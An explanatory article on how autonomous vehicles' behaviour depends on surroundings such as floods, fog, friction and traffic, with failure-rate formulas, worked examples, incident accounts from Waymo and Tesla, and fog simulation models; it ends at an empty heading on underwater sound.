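# Environment sensitivity in autonomous systems: how behaviour that depends on its surroundings is modelled and tested

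## What environment sensitivity is

Environment sensitivity is the degree to which an autonomous system's behaviour or safety changes when its surroundings change. These systems include driverless cars, underwater vehicles, robots and military drones. Their makers cannot test them everywhere they will operate, so a system that has never failed in one city, season or stretch of water may fail in another, even though nobody has altered it and nothing in it has broken.

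On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same software could not have made this mistake on a dry road with the same limit. According to the notice, all 3,791 affected driving systems had the defect, including those in cars that had never met a flood.

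### The terms

For a tester, an autonomous system is one whose controller turns a stream of sensor observations into commands by itself. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that a tester varies the steering commands when a person steers the machine, but has to vary the surroundings when the machine is autonomous. This is because an autonomous machine's sensor observations depend on where it has already moved, so nobody can write them down in advance.

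An environmental factor is a measurable feature of the surroundings that can vary and may affect the system, such as fog density, road friction, the speed of a water current or the depth of standing water. A scenario is a specified course of events in a specified setting, which a tester uses as one test. In *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020) reviewed six earlier definitions and defined a scenario more strictly, as a quantitative description of the vehicle, the static surroundings and whatever moves or changes, from the first relevant event to the last. What counts as static depends on what is being studied. A road, for example, is static unless a change in its temperature matters to the vehicle.

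A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction even though no component has broken. The term comes from ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) contrasts this standard with ISO 26262, an older one about hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour. ISO 21448 deals with systems whose intended behaviour is not good enough for the situation. This shortcoming is called a "functional insufficiency", and the triggering condition activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. The car keeps its distance as intended in one scenario, but in another, on a curve, the radar detects the vehicle ahead late, and the car brakes too late and hits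 it from behind.

Triggering conditions often come in combinations. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) reproduces the standard's wording, which allows for several conditions that build up gradually. The notice limits Waymo's defect to flooded lanes on higher-speed roads, so the defect needed two conditions. If slower roads really were unaffected, a tester who tried floods only on slow roads and fast roads only in the dry would have missed the defect.

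The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. *Defining the operating environment*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, calls for this definition to stay correct throughout the system's working life, because the list of hazards is based on it.

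### Response and exposure

Let *e* stand for one environment, i.e. one complete setting of everything outside the system, including what other road users do. Let *R* stand for the system's response, so that *r* = *R*(*e*) is what the system does in *e*, from start to finish. A requirement is a rule that looks at *r*, and at *e* where necessary, and returns "met" or "broken". Elimelech and colleagues write out what goes on inside *R* as three equations (with *e* here for their *env*):

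z = h(ξ, e)
u = g(z)
dξ/dt = f(ξ, u, e)

Here ξ is the system's state (for a car, its position, heading, steering angle and speed), z is the sensor output and u is the command from the controller g. The environment appears in the first and third equations but not the second. The controller receives information about its surroundings only through the sensors, but the surroundings also act directly on the machine's body. Because the three equations run in a loop, with each movement changing the next observation, testing the controller alone does not give *R*(*e*).

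Whether a car behaved correctly depends as much on the choice of requirement as on the car's response. In San Francisco in November 2026, heavy rain led to nearly the opposite of the April incident. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that blocked intersections, seemingly because they could not drive through water or were avoiding it, and one that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk. A car that stops at the water's edge meets the requirement to stay out of floods but may break the one to keep intersections clear.

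Now let *p*(*e*) be the share of scenarios at a given site in which the system meets environment *e*. This is the system's exposure. The failure rate at that site is the sum of the shares of all the environments in which the system breaks the requirement:

F = Σ p(e), over every e in which R(e) breaks the requirement

If the same *e* sometimes ends well and sometimes badly by chance, each *p*(*e*) is multiplied by the probability of failure in *e*. Under this formula, a failure rate can change in two ways. A software update alters *R*, so that a different set of environments ends in failure, while a move to a new site alters *p*, so that the same failures occur more or less often. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers both in one statistical model. Its example of a changed vehicle is a thoroughly retrained component, and its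 example of changed surroundings is a move to another country. *R* can also drift without an update from the maker if the system keeps learning in service.

Sensitivity is a property of *R*. A car that cannot cope with ice is just as sensitive to ice in Singapore as in Oslo, but its record will show this only in Oslo. A car's exposure can also change while it stays in one city. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo, which had opened in Denver that September, was still testing its cars in snow.

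*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example in which an unchanged vehicle drives in the same city across the seasons. Adverse scenarios (rain, poor visibility, dense traffic in bad light) make up 14% of what the vehicle meets in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. If we assume that it fails in one adverse scenario in a thousand and never otherwise, its failure rate is 1.4 per 10,000 scenarios in autumn and winter and 0.9 in spring and summer, a drop of more than a third caused entirely by the change in its surroundings.

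Fewer adverse scenarios do not guarantee a lower failure rate, however. If summer's smaller share of adverse scenarios consisted mostly of low sun, and the vehicle failed in low sun twice as often as in winter's mixture, the summer rate would be 1.8 per 10,000, higher than winter's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow for this by assuming 90% confidence, rather than certainty, that summer is no worse. On that and their other assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence about summer as about 120 summer ones. The ratio depends on the numbers they chose, but it gives an idea of how much weaker a good record can become as evidence when the surroundings change.

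Waymo first responded to the flood problem by reducing its cars' exposure to it. From 20 April, it used weather rules and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Three weeks later, in a letter to the company headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator wrote that the remedy was still under development. Limiting exposure is quick, but it depends on accurate forecasts and maps. After these changes, which Engadget calls a software update, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there. On 23 November, Waymo avoided the exposure entirely by suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of the forecast storms.

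The literature has no settled name for the whole problem, and existing terms tend to cover either the response or the exposure. "Robustness", "performance boundary" and "triggering condition" all concern the response, *R*. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses "operating envelope" and notes that engineers still need methods to tell whether a system in difficulty has left its envelope or has an incorrect model of it. For exposure, software-reliability engineers call *p*(*e*) the "operational profile". *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how to update this profile after deployment by counting how often each class of input occurs and, for vehicles, pooling the counts across the fleet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use "target operational domain" and insist that it must be a distribution.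 The failure rate depends on how often it rains, for example, but an ODD specifies only that rain is allowed.

### Gradual and abrupt sensitivity

The radar on the curved road shows gradual sensitivity. Suppose it sees 10 degrees to either side of straight ahead. On a bend of radius ρ, it can detect a stationary car in its lane at a distance of about 2ρ sin 10°, or 69 metres for a radius of 200 metres, 52 metres for 150 and 35 metres for 100. This distance shrinks in proportion to the radius, so a slightly tighter bend makes the warning slightly later.

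Sensitivity is abrupt when a small change in conditions produces a different kind of outcome. Suppose a car brakes for an object only if its detector gives that object a score of at least 0.5. A little extra haze lowers a stationary lorry's score from 0.51 to 0.49 for the whole approach, so the car hits the lorry at full speed instead of stopping. A performance boundary is the place in the space of conditions where such a change happens.

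A pass-or-fail requirement tends to blur the distinction between gradual and abrupt changes in behaviour, because both appear as a sharp line between passing and failing. If the car with the narrow radar needs 40 metres to stop, it meets the requirement "no collision" on bends with a radius above about 115 metres and fails it on tighter ones. On bends just below that radius, it touches the other car at walking pace or less, but just past the haze boundary it does not brake at all. Telling the two kinds of change apart requires looking at the response itself (the distance, the speed at impact) as well as the verdict.

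This difference determines how much can be inferred from a test about similar conditions. Results for bends of 100 and 200 metres give a very good estimate of the result for 150 metres. One test on each side of the haze boundary shows that a boundary lies between them, but little about where, and two tests on the same side don't show that it exists. Researchers are therefore interested in algorithms that search for such boundaries with as few tests as possible.

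### Why nobody can test every condition

Testing every combination of environmental conditions is practical only when there are few factors. Ten factors with five levels each give 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per simulated test, one computer would need about eighteen and a half years to run them all, and a thousand computers would need just under a week. Ten factors are therefore just about manageable in a fast simulation, but not on a test track. With twenty factors at five levels, the same thousand computers would need about 180,000 years.

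*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) sorts possible triggering conditions into a tree. Environmental conditions branch into weather and illumination, weather branches into rain, snow, fog and others, and each of these is divided into light, medium and heavy. With "none" as a fourth level, rain, snow and fog alone make 64 combinations, before counting the light, the road surface or the traffic. A tester can leave out combinations that hardly ever occur, but the levels are coarse, and tests based on them can miss a boundary that lies between medium and heavy fog. Some environments have no complete grid. In the obstacle course that Elimelech and colleagues use as their example, the number of obstacles isn't fixed, so the number of factors isn't either.

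The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US Department of Defense, also holds that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every context in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision. It says commanders need another reason to trust the system in situations unlike those tested.

Letting a system run and counting its failures, without trying to cover the conditions it may meet, is impractical for rare accidents because it takes too many miles. Zhao and colleagues mention one fatal event in 10 billion miles as the sort of rate a successful driverless car might achieve. To claim that rate with 95% confidence, in the classical sense that a worse car would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through without a fatality, takes about 30 billion miles without one. When they wrote, in 2020, Waymo had driven a little over 20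 million miles on public roads. Even 30 billion miles would support the claim only for the software that drove them, in the mixture of conditions it met. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) places the same restriction on its own estimates, which hold only until the next significant software update or change of environment.

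## How surroundings change what a system does

The surroundings affect an autonomous system through its sensors (*h*) and its body (*f*). Its response also depends on its controller (*g*), which may contain rules that switch at a threshold, or a neural network that was not trained on anything like its current input. Other road users, unlike fog or ice, respond to what the system does. A small early error can grow from one step to the next.

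### Degraded sensing

In bad visibility, a car usually still recognises an object, but later, with less road left in which to brake.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured this delay for stop signs. They sent a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They passed the images from its front camera to five object detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR), all trained on COCO, a large public collection of photographs. Each detector returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the image contains a stop sign. The researchers set values below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five. They required the average to reach 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, roughly its stopping distance on a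 dry road, and to stay above 0.75 from then on.

The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's compass direction, at three levels each. Combining these with four states of the sign gave 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4): unobstructed, slightly hidden by an ambulance, more hidden by the ambulance, and in front of a fire engine that made it hard to pick out. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added obstructions such as trees and bushes, as well as signs with graffiti or altered colours.

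With a clear sky and an unobstructed sign, the average confidence passed 0.75 well before 25.55 metres and kept rising. Fog density and the sun's height made the most difference of the five weather factors. YOLOv8's confidence, for example, fell with each increase in fog, whatever the state of the sign. The result for the sun is harder to interpret. Vassilev and colleagues mostly describe its lowest setting in the first set, 10 degrees below the horizon, as night, but in one test they describe it as severe glare, which affects a camera differently from darkness.

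Vassilev and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,028 scenarios failed the requirement. They describe eight failures in detail, and the four from the first set all have the same ambulance partly hiding the sign:

| Conditions, besides the ambulance | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, daylight | about 0 | just under 13.55 m |
| Heavy rain, sun below the horizon | about 0 | about 12.55 m |
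| Heavy rain, some cloud, daylight | about 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rain, fog, heavy cloud, sun below the horizon | about 0 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance accounts for nearly all of the delay, and the worst weather in the table adds only another two metres or so. At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 metres in the one-second reaction time the researchers use in their example, so in all four cases it would start to brake about when it reached the sign. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that bad conditions compound one another. These four cases are weak evidence for that, because the ambulance alone was enough to cause a failure, though the conclusion may well be true across all their tests.

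They also measured sensitivity by how much the five detectors disagreed. This works when conditions confuse some of the detectors but not others. It fails when all five miss the sign, as Vassilev and colleagues found on a real road. A person drove a test vehicle at 25 mph towards a stop sign with someone standing partly in front of it. At 19 metres, the stopping distance for that speed, all five detectors returned a confidence of about zero, so they barely disagreed when the danger was greatest. Their average confidence did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres. In a second run, at 10 mph, the average was above 0.75 from 28 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres and recovered by 7. Both runs are good evidence that partly hidden signs cause trouble with real cameras too. They don't test the findings about fog and sun, because neither run involved those conditions.

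A car that detects when its view of the road is poor can slow down or alert its driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) does this. FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive person at the wheel. The agency had reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, it was looking at nine crashes and had upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

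The suspected defect is in the software that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In a passage quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), NHTSA says that the crash data raise concerns about both the original version of this software and a later update. *Teslas Full Self Driving Is on the Cusp of a Recall* quotes another passage, which says that the software in the crashes under review missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. These concerns are grounds for an investigation but don't establish a defect. The failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust. In a letter requesting information from Tesla, NHTSA describes such conditions as relatively common.

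### Changed physics

A wet road lengthens a car's stopping distance even when its sensors work perfectly. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time stops in 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (0.25). Yet in every simulated test, including those in the heaviest rain, they required the car to recognise a sign only from the dry-road stopping distance. A car that recognised the sign at 30 metres in a downpour would pass, although by their wet-road figure it would need another 20 metres to stop. The tests therefore isolate how rain affects the cameras but understate the danger it poses to the car.

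Low friction can also stop a car from moving at all. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Txt2Sce*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in CARLA. On wet, slippery roads, it sometimes failed to set off, although its controller kept sending commands. When the researchers reproduced the failure, they found that the controller was applying a lot of throttle and a large steering angle at the same time. A tyre's grip has to cover both the forward and the sideways force:

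√(F_forward² + F_sideways²) ≤ μN

Here μ is the friction coefficient and N is the load on the tyre. The commands required more grip than the right-hand side allowed, so the front wheels slipped and the car did not move. The same commands would have worked on a dry road, where μ is higher. Autoware did not check whether the road could provide the grip its commands required.

Water currents and wind have a similar effect on underwater vehicles and drones. Suppose an underwater vehicle moves at 1.5 m/s through the water and must travel 3 kilometres out against a current and 3 kilometres back with it. In still water the trip takes 67 minutes. A current of 0.5 m/s lengthens it to 75 minutes, and one of 1 m/s to two hours. Against a current of 1.5 m/s the vehicle makes no headway. With a battery that lasts 100 minutes, it would complete the trip in a current of 0.85 m/s but not in one of 0.9 m/s.

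### Other road users

Ji and colleagues' tests of Autoware also provide evidence about other road users. They had a language model convert accident reports, filed in California by operators of autonomous vehicles, into simulated scenarios, and chose 33 as starting points. They then varied the weather, traffic lights, obstacles and other road users. Autoware collided with something in 179 of the 1,832 scenarios they ran.

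Of those collisions, 62.5% happened in scenarios with two other road users, although there were only about half as many of these scenarios as there were with one. Even if all the remaining collisions happened in scenarios with one other road user, a collision was about 3.3 times as likely with two (62.5 ÷ 37.5 × 2). Oncoming vehicles caused particular trouble. Inserting a stationary obstacle also raised Autoware's error rate by 36.9%, even when the obstacle was not in the car's way.

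Results from crowded scenes need careful interpretation because these scenes also put more load on the software. Ji and colleagues found that Autoware sometimes failed to start in complex scenarios, which took longer to initialise. The destination arrived after the control modules had begun waiting for a path, and the modules never recovered. The researchers fixed this startup-order bug for their experiments, since the failures would otherwise have looked like difficulty handling traffic.

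*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how holiday gridlock around 4 July held up Waymo's driverless taxis for so long that their batteries ran out. The dead cars then blocked traffic for hours. A simulation that lasts a minute or two would not reproduce this failure, however many vehicles it contained, because the failure depends on how long the jam lasts.

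### Rules that switch at a threshold

Many driving decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a car at a junction waits or goes. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) looked for failures at the point where an autopilot switches from approaching cautiously to crossing. They tested four open-source autopilots (Apollo, Autoware and those of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators) and calculated the positions and speeds at which the choice between waiting and going was closest. They included only situations in which a safe course of action existed, so that any accident was the autopilot's fault. Most of the accidents they found happened because the autopilot overestimated what the car could do once it had started to cross.

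Suppose a car has to clear 20 metres of junction from a standstill, and its autopilot assumes an acceleration of 2.5 m/s². The crossing takes √(2 × 20 / 2.5) = 4 seconds, in which time an oncoming vehicle at 15 m/s covers 60 metres. The autopilot waits if the vehicle is nearer than 60 metres and goes if it is farther away. If a slippery road limits the car to 2 m/s², the crossing takes about 4.5 seconds and needs a gap of 67 metres. When the oncoming vehicle is between 60 and 67 metres away, the autopilot still pulls out, but the car can't clear the junction in time.

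Outside that band, the autopilot's mistake about its own acceleration does no harm, because the car waits anyway if the other vehicle is nearer and has more than enough time if it is farther away. A tester who picked the gap at random between 0 and 200 metres would choose one inside the band about once in 28 tests. If the speeds varied as well, only certain combinations of gap and speed would reveal the fault, so Li and colleagues consider random simulation a poor way to find such defects.

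A threshold can also be too cautious, and Li and colleagues observed autopilots that stayed safe but risked causing congestion. Waymo's cars were not cautious enough around water in the April flood, and too cautious around it in the November storm that Engadget reported. Moving a threshold makes one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common. To reduce both, a car has to estimate the water's depth more accurately.

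### Inputs unlike the training data

A neural network's accuracy on a test set is an average over inputs that resemble its training examples. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, took an image classifier that was right on 91% of its test images and added simulated raindrops to the images, as if there were water on the lens. Some drops didn't change how the network labelled a picture of a car or a deer, but drops of a different size or in a different place did. Langford notes that nobody can tell in advance which drops will have an effect.

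He therefore used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the most interesting examples so far, to find raindrops whose effects were as varied as possible. After 30 generations, the search had settled on large drops near the centre of the image, unsurprisingly, since the object is usually there. This means "rain on the lens" is too coarse a description of the environmental factor, because the effect depends on the drops' size and position.

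Raindrops also hide part of the picture, so some of their effect is ordinary degraded sensing. One of Vassilev and colleagues' tests better separates degraded sensing from other effects of the surroundings. In clear weather, with the sun high and nothing blocking the stop sign, the researchers altered the sign's contrast, texture and colour. The detectors' average confidence was about 0.65 from 43.55 to 34.55 metres, fell to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, rose to 0.70 at 22.55 metres and fell again to 0.42 at 16.55 metres. It became reliably high only at about 8 metres. The same detectors had no difficulty with a normal sign in good weather in the same simulator, so the artificial graphics cannot fully explain the results.

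This pattern matters for testing because it contradicts the assumption that things get easier to recognise as they get closer. A tester who checked the altered sign only at 22.55 metres would have recorded a near pass, but a check nine metres farther away or six metres closer would have shown a clear failure. On a moving car, such swings could also make the software start braking and then release the brakes.

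### Feedback

A steering controller might turn a sideways error of *x* into an error of *kx* at its next step. After 50 steps, an error of 1 centimetre has practically vanished if *k* is 0.9, but has grown to 117 centimetres if *k* is 1.1. The surroundings can alter *k*, for instance when a slippery road weakens the car's corrections or poor visibility delays them. A modest change in conditions can therefore determine whether the system corrects its errors or amplifies them.

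A whole fleet can go wrong in a similar way. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars came to a standstill at junctions with dark traffic lights. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) gives the company's explanation. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they occasionally ask a remote human agent for confirmation. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

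The junctions were not unusual, but more cars needed help at the same time. *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* quotes the company as saying that the same strategy had been effective in smaller outages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agents can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, few cars wait for long. At 70, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one faces a five-minute delay. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars, so a queue of that size is conceivable.

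Stationary cars then make the problem worse by blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one might first require freeing another. Each blocked junction probably also gave more cars reason to ask for help. Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not have revealed these effects.

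The delays affected other people. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

It is harder to judge how well the cars coped overall. Waymo says they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but has not said how many they approached. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, and about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand. If both figures are right, the cars made a long stop at fewer than a quarter of the dark signals they met, and possibly at far fewer, since some of the stops may have been in ordinary traffic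 jams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock primarily to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, but Waymo has an interest in saying so, and these figures don't show how much its own cars contributed.

### Several factors at once

Bad weather often affects a system by more than one of these routes. Ji and colleagues report that 73.7% of Autoware's collisions happened in rain or fog, and they conclude that Autoware performs poorly in low visibility and on slippery surfaces. The figure supports this conclusion only if less than 73.7% of all the tests took place in rain or fog, because otherwise collisions were no more frequent in that weather than in other conditions. They do not report that share.

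The tests were built from sunny scenarios, with a version generated for every type of weather. If the types were sun, rain and fog, in equal numbers, two thirds of the tests were in rain or fog, and collisions would have been roughly 1.4 times as likely there as in sunshine. If only half the tests were in bad weather, collisions would have been roughly 2.8 times as likely.

The evidence on the first assumption is thin. If weather had no effect, we would expect about 119 of the 179 collisions, give or take 6, to happen in rain or fog. The actual number was 132. That gap would be just large enough to be noteworthy if the collisions were independent, but they all come from variations on 33 scenarios. One difficult junction that appears in many versions could account for several of the extra collisions.

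Even a reliable figure would not show why Autoware crashed more often in bad weather, because the published percentage combines the effects of reduced visibility and altered friction. Ji and colleagues changed both whenever they made a scenario rainy or foggy. In rain, they set visibility to between 100 and 500 metres and the friction coefficient to between 0.2 and 0.5. In fog, they set visibility to between 50 and 100 metres and the friction coefficient to between 0.5 and 0.8.

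The following example varies them separately. A car travels at *v* = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and takes 0.5 seconds to react. Its stopping distance is

S = 0.5v + v²/(2μg)

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car stops in 35.5 metres, and with 0.3 it needs 78.0. Assume that it detects a stationary obstacle at 100 metres in clear air and at 60 metres in fog. The table gives the distance left over when the car has stopped:

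| | Dry road (μ = 0.8) | Slick road (μ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air (detects at 100 m) | 64.5 m | 22.0 m |
| Fog (detects at 60 m) | 24.5 m | −18.0 m |

The car can stop in time in fog or on a slick road, but when the two are combined it needs 18 metres more than it has, and it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h. A tester who started from good conditions and changed one factor at a time would record three passes and miss the failure.

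In this example, the effects of fog and a slick surface add together. Fog reduces the margin by 40 metres on either road, and the slick surface reduces it by 42.5 metres in fog or clear air. The starting margin of 64.5 metres is larger than either reduction but smaller than their sum. A tester who had recorded the distances in the first three tests could have predicted the fourth result by subtraction (64.5 − 40 − 42.5 = −18), but could not have predicted it from three pass results alone.

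This subtraction works because the car's speed stays the same. A car that slowed to about 17 m/s when it was both foggy and slippery would stop in time, but it would have to recognise both conditions, and a warning system like the one under investigation at Tesla covers only fog. The choice of reaction time matters less. Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for autonomous cars in California. At 0.9 seconds, every margin in the table shrinks by 8 metres, but the same three cases still pass and the fourth still fails.

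The performance boundary for friction also depends on fog. In clear air, the car stops in time if the friction coefficient is above about 0.23, but in fog the coefficient must be above about 0.41. Vassilev and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, so both values can occur on real roads. On a road with a coefficient of 0.3, a car that has passed all its tests in clear air will fail to stop in time for an obstacle in fog.

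## How knowledge of an environment is built into a simulation

The last example assumed that fog shortens the car's detection distance from 100 metres to 60. To find out how fog actually affects a car, a tester needs a model of fog, and to find out how often fog occurs, a record of the weather. An environment model combines the two. It generates the surroundings that the system meets (*e* in the earlier notation) and, where the records allow, gives the likelihood of each condition (*p*(*e*)).

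To build an environment model, modellers list the factors that might matter, gather measurements of them, choose a physical formula or a statistical distribution, and fit it to the data. They then work out which conditions occur together and how extreme they can get, and record where the numbers came from and where they stop being valid.

Researchers have paid more attention to modelling environments than to the knowledge that goes into the models. Kneer, Kamsties and Schmid (2020), in *Environment Modeling for Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 58 papers on systems that adapt to their surroundings. Modelling and design each came up in 39 papers, but only nine dealt with finding out what the surroundings are like, mostly in a few sentences about interviews or meetings. Only one paper discussed whether the environment model was correct and complete. The review covered only papers that mentioned requirements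 engineering, so it probably missed most work on sensors and weather, which relies more on measurement.

### Listing the factors

For driverless cars, the usual starting list is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard that sorts operating conditions into three main branches. "Scenery elements" are things that stay in place, such as junctions, lane layouts and the road surface. "Environmental conditions" cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. "Dynamic elements" are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard divides each branch further, splitting weather, for example, into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

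The taxonomy gives a shared vocabulary to people who define an operational design domain (ODD) and people who write test scenarios. A tester can then check whether a scenario lies inside the ODD, outside it or on its boundary, and which parts of the ODD have no tests. This works only if the boundaries are measurable, as *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) points out. For example, testers may disagree about whether a morning counts as foggy, so the boundary should be a measured value such as visibility below 100 metres.

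*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that ISO 34503 isn't really a taxonomy of operational design domains (ODDs), because its attributes can describe any surroundings, whether or not a system was designed for them. This is an advantage for building environment models, since the same list can describe both a city and the limits of a car that will drive there. But the taxonomy doesn't include how often each condition occurs, and a list made for roads is of limited use elsewhere. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) mentions a separate taxonomy for autonomous ships.

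### Light in fog

Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. Light that starts with intensity I₀ therefore has, after *d* metres, the intensity

I = I₀ exp(−βd)

The extinction coefficient β measures how thick the fog is. Modellers can calculate it from the size of the droplets, as *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) does with Mie theory, which describes how small spheres scatter and absorb light. They can also measure it. *SynFog* (2024) filled an indoor chamber with mist, used fans to spread it evenly, and tracked its density with a laser while taking photographs to compare with simulated ones.

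Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility *V*, the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its value in clear air. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives V = (ln 20)/β, or roughly 3/β.

A camera image needs a second term, because fog also scatters daylight into the lens. For an object at distance *d*, the brightness of a pixel is

I = J exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd))

where J is the object's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog. Distant objects therefore fade to the colour of the fog and not to black. A lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, sends its light through the fog twice, so its return from distance *d* shrinks by exp(−2βd).

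Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used these formulas to add fog to 666 driving scenes from the CARLA simulator. Each 20-second scene comes in a clear version and three foggy ones. The first three columns below give their settings, and the other two follow from the formulas:

| Fog | β (per metre) | Visibility | Object's light reaching a camera from 50 m | Lidar return from 50 m, compared with clear air |
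|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.018 | about 165 m | 41% | 17% |
| Moderate | 0.030 | 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| Dense | 0.060 | 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Fog can also make a lidar detect things that are not there, because the droplets reflect the pulse. The algorithm in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), which Panwar and colleagues use, starts with a scan recorded in clear weather. For every point, it weakens the original return, then calculates in 10-centimetre steps how strongly the fog would reflect. If the fog's reflection is stronger, the algorithm moves the point closer to the sensor. Unlike an earlier, simpler method, it produced a half circle of false points around the car, similar to the one in a real foggy scan.

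There is still no standard way to simulate fog for lidar, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). One of the models it reviews was built to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. The effect of an error in β, the fog's attenuation coefficient, grows with distance, so a model that closely matches the chamber measurements can still be badly wrong at the longer distances found on a motorway. In dense fog, a value of β that is 10% too low overstates the lidar return by 43% at 30 metres and more than triples it at 100 metres.

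Real fog is also patchy. Suppose a 100-metre stretch of road contains 20 metres of dense fog and is otherwise clear. If the fog lies right in front of the car, 30% of the light from an object 50 metres away gets through. If the fog lies at the far end, all of the light gets through. A simulator with one β for the whole scene spreads the same fog evenly over the 100 metres, so it gives 55% in both cases.

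Panwar and colleagues built their dataset because testers can't get real fog at a chosen density, and real fog usually comes with changes in light and traffic. Their scenes keep everything else identical, so any difference in a detector's performance is due to the fog. However, this means the simulated drivers behave exactly as they did in clear weather. To estimate the risk of a collision in fog, a tester would also have to model how people drive in it.

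They left the radar data unchanged because a car radar's wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is far larger than fog droplets, which measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. The physics supports this choice, but the choice helps to produce one of their results, that adding radar improves detection at every fog density. The experiment measures how useful radar is if fog does not affect it, and the evidence that fog does not affect real radar comes from measurements made elsewhere.

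### Sound under water

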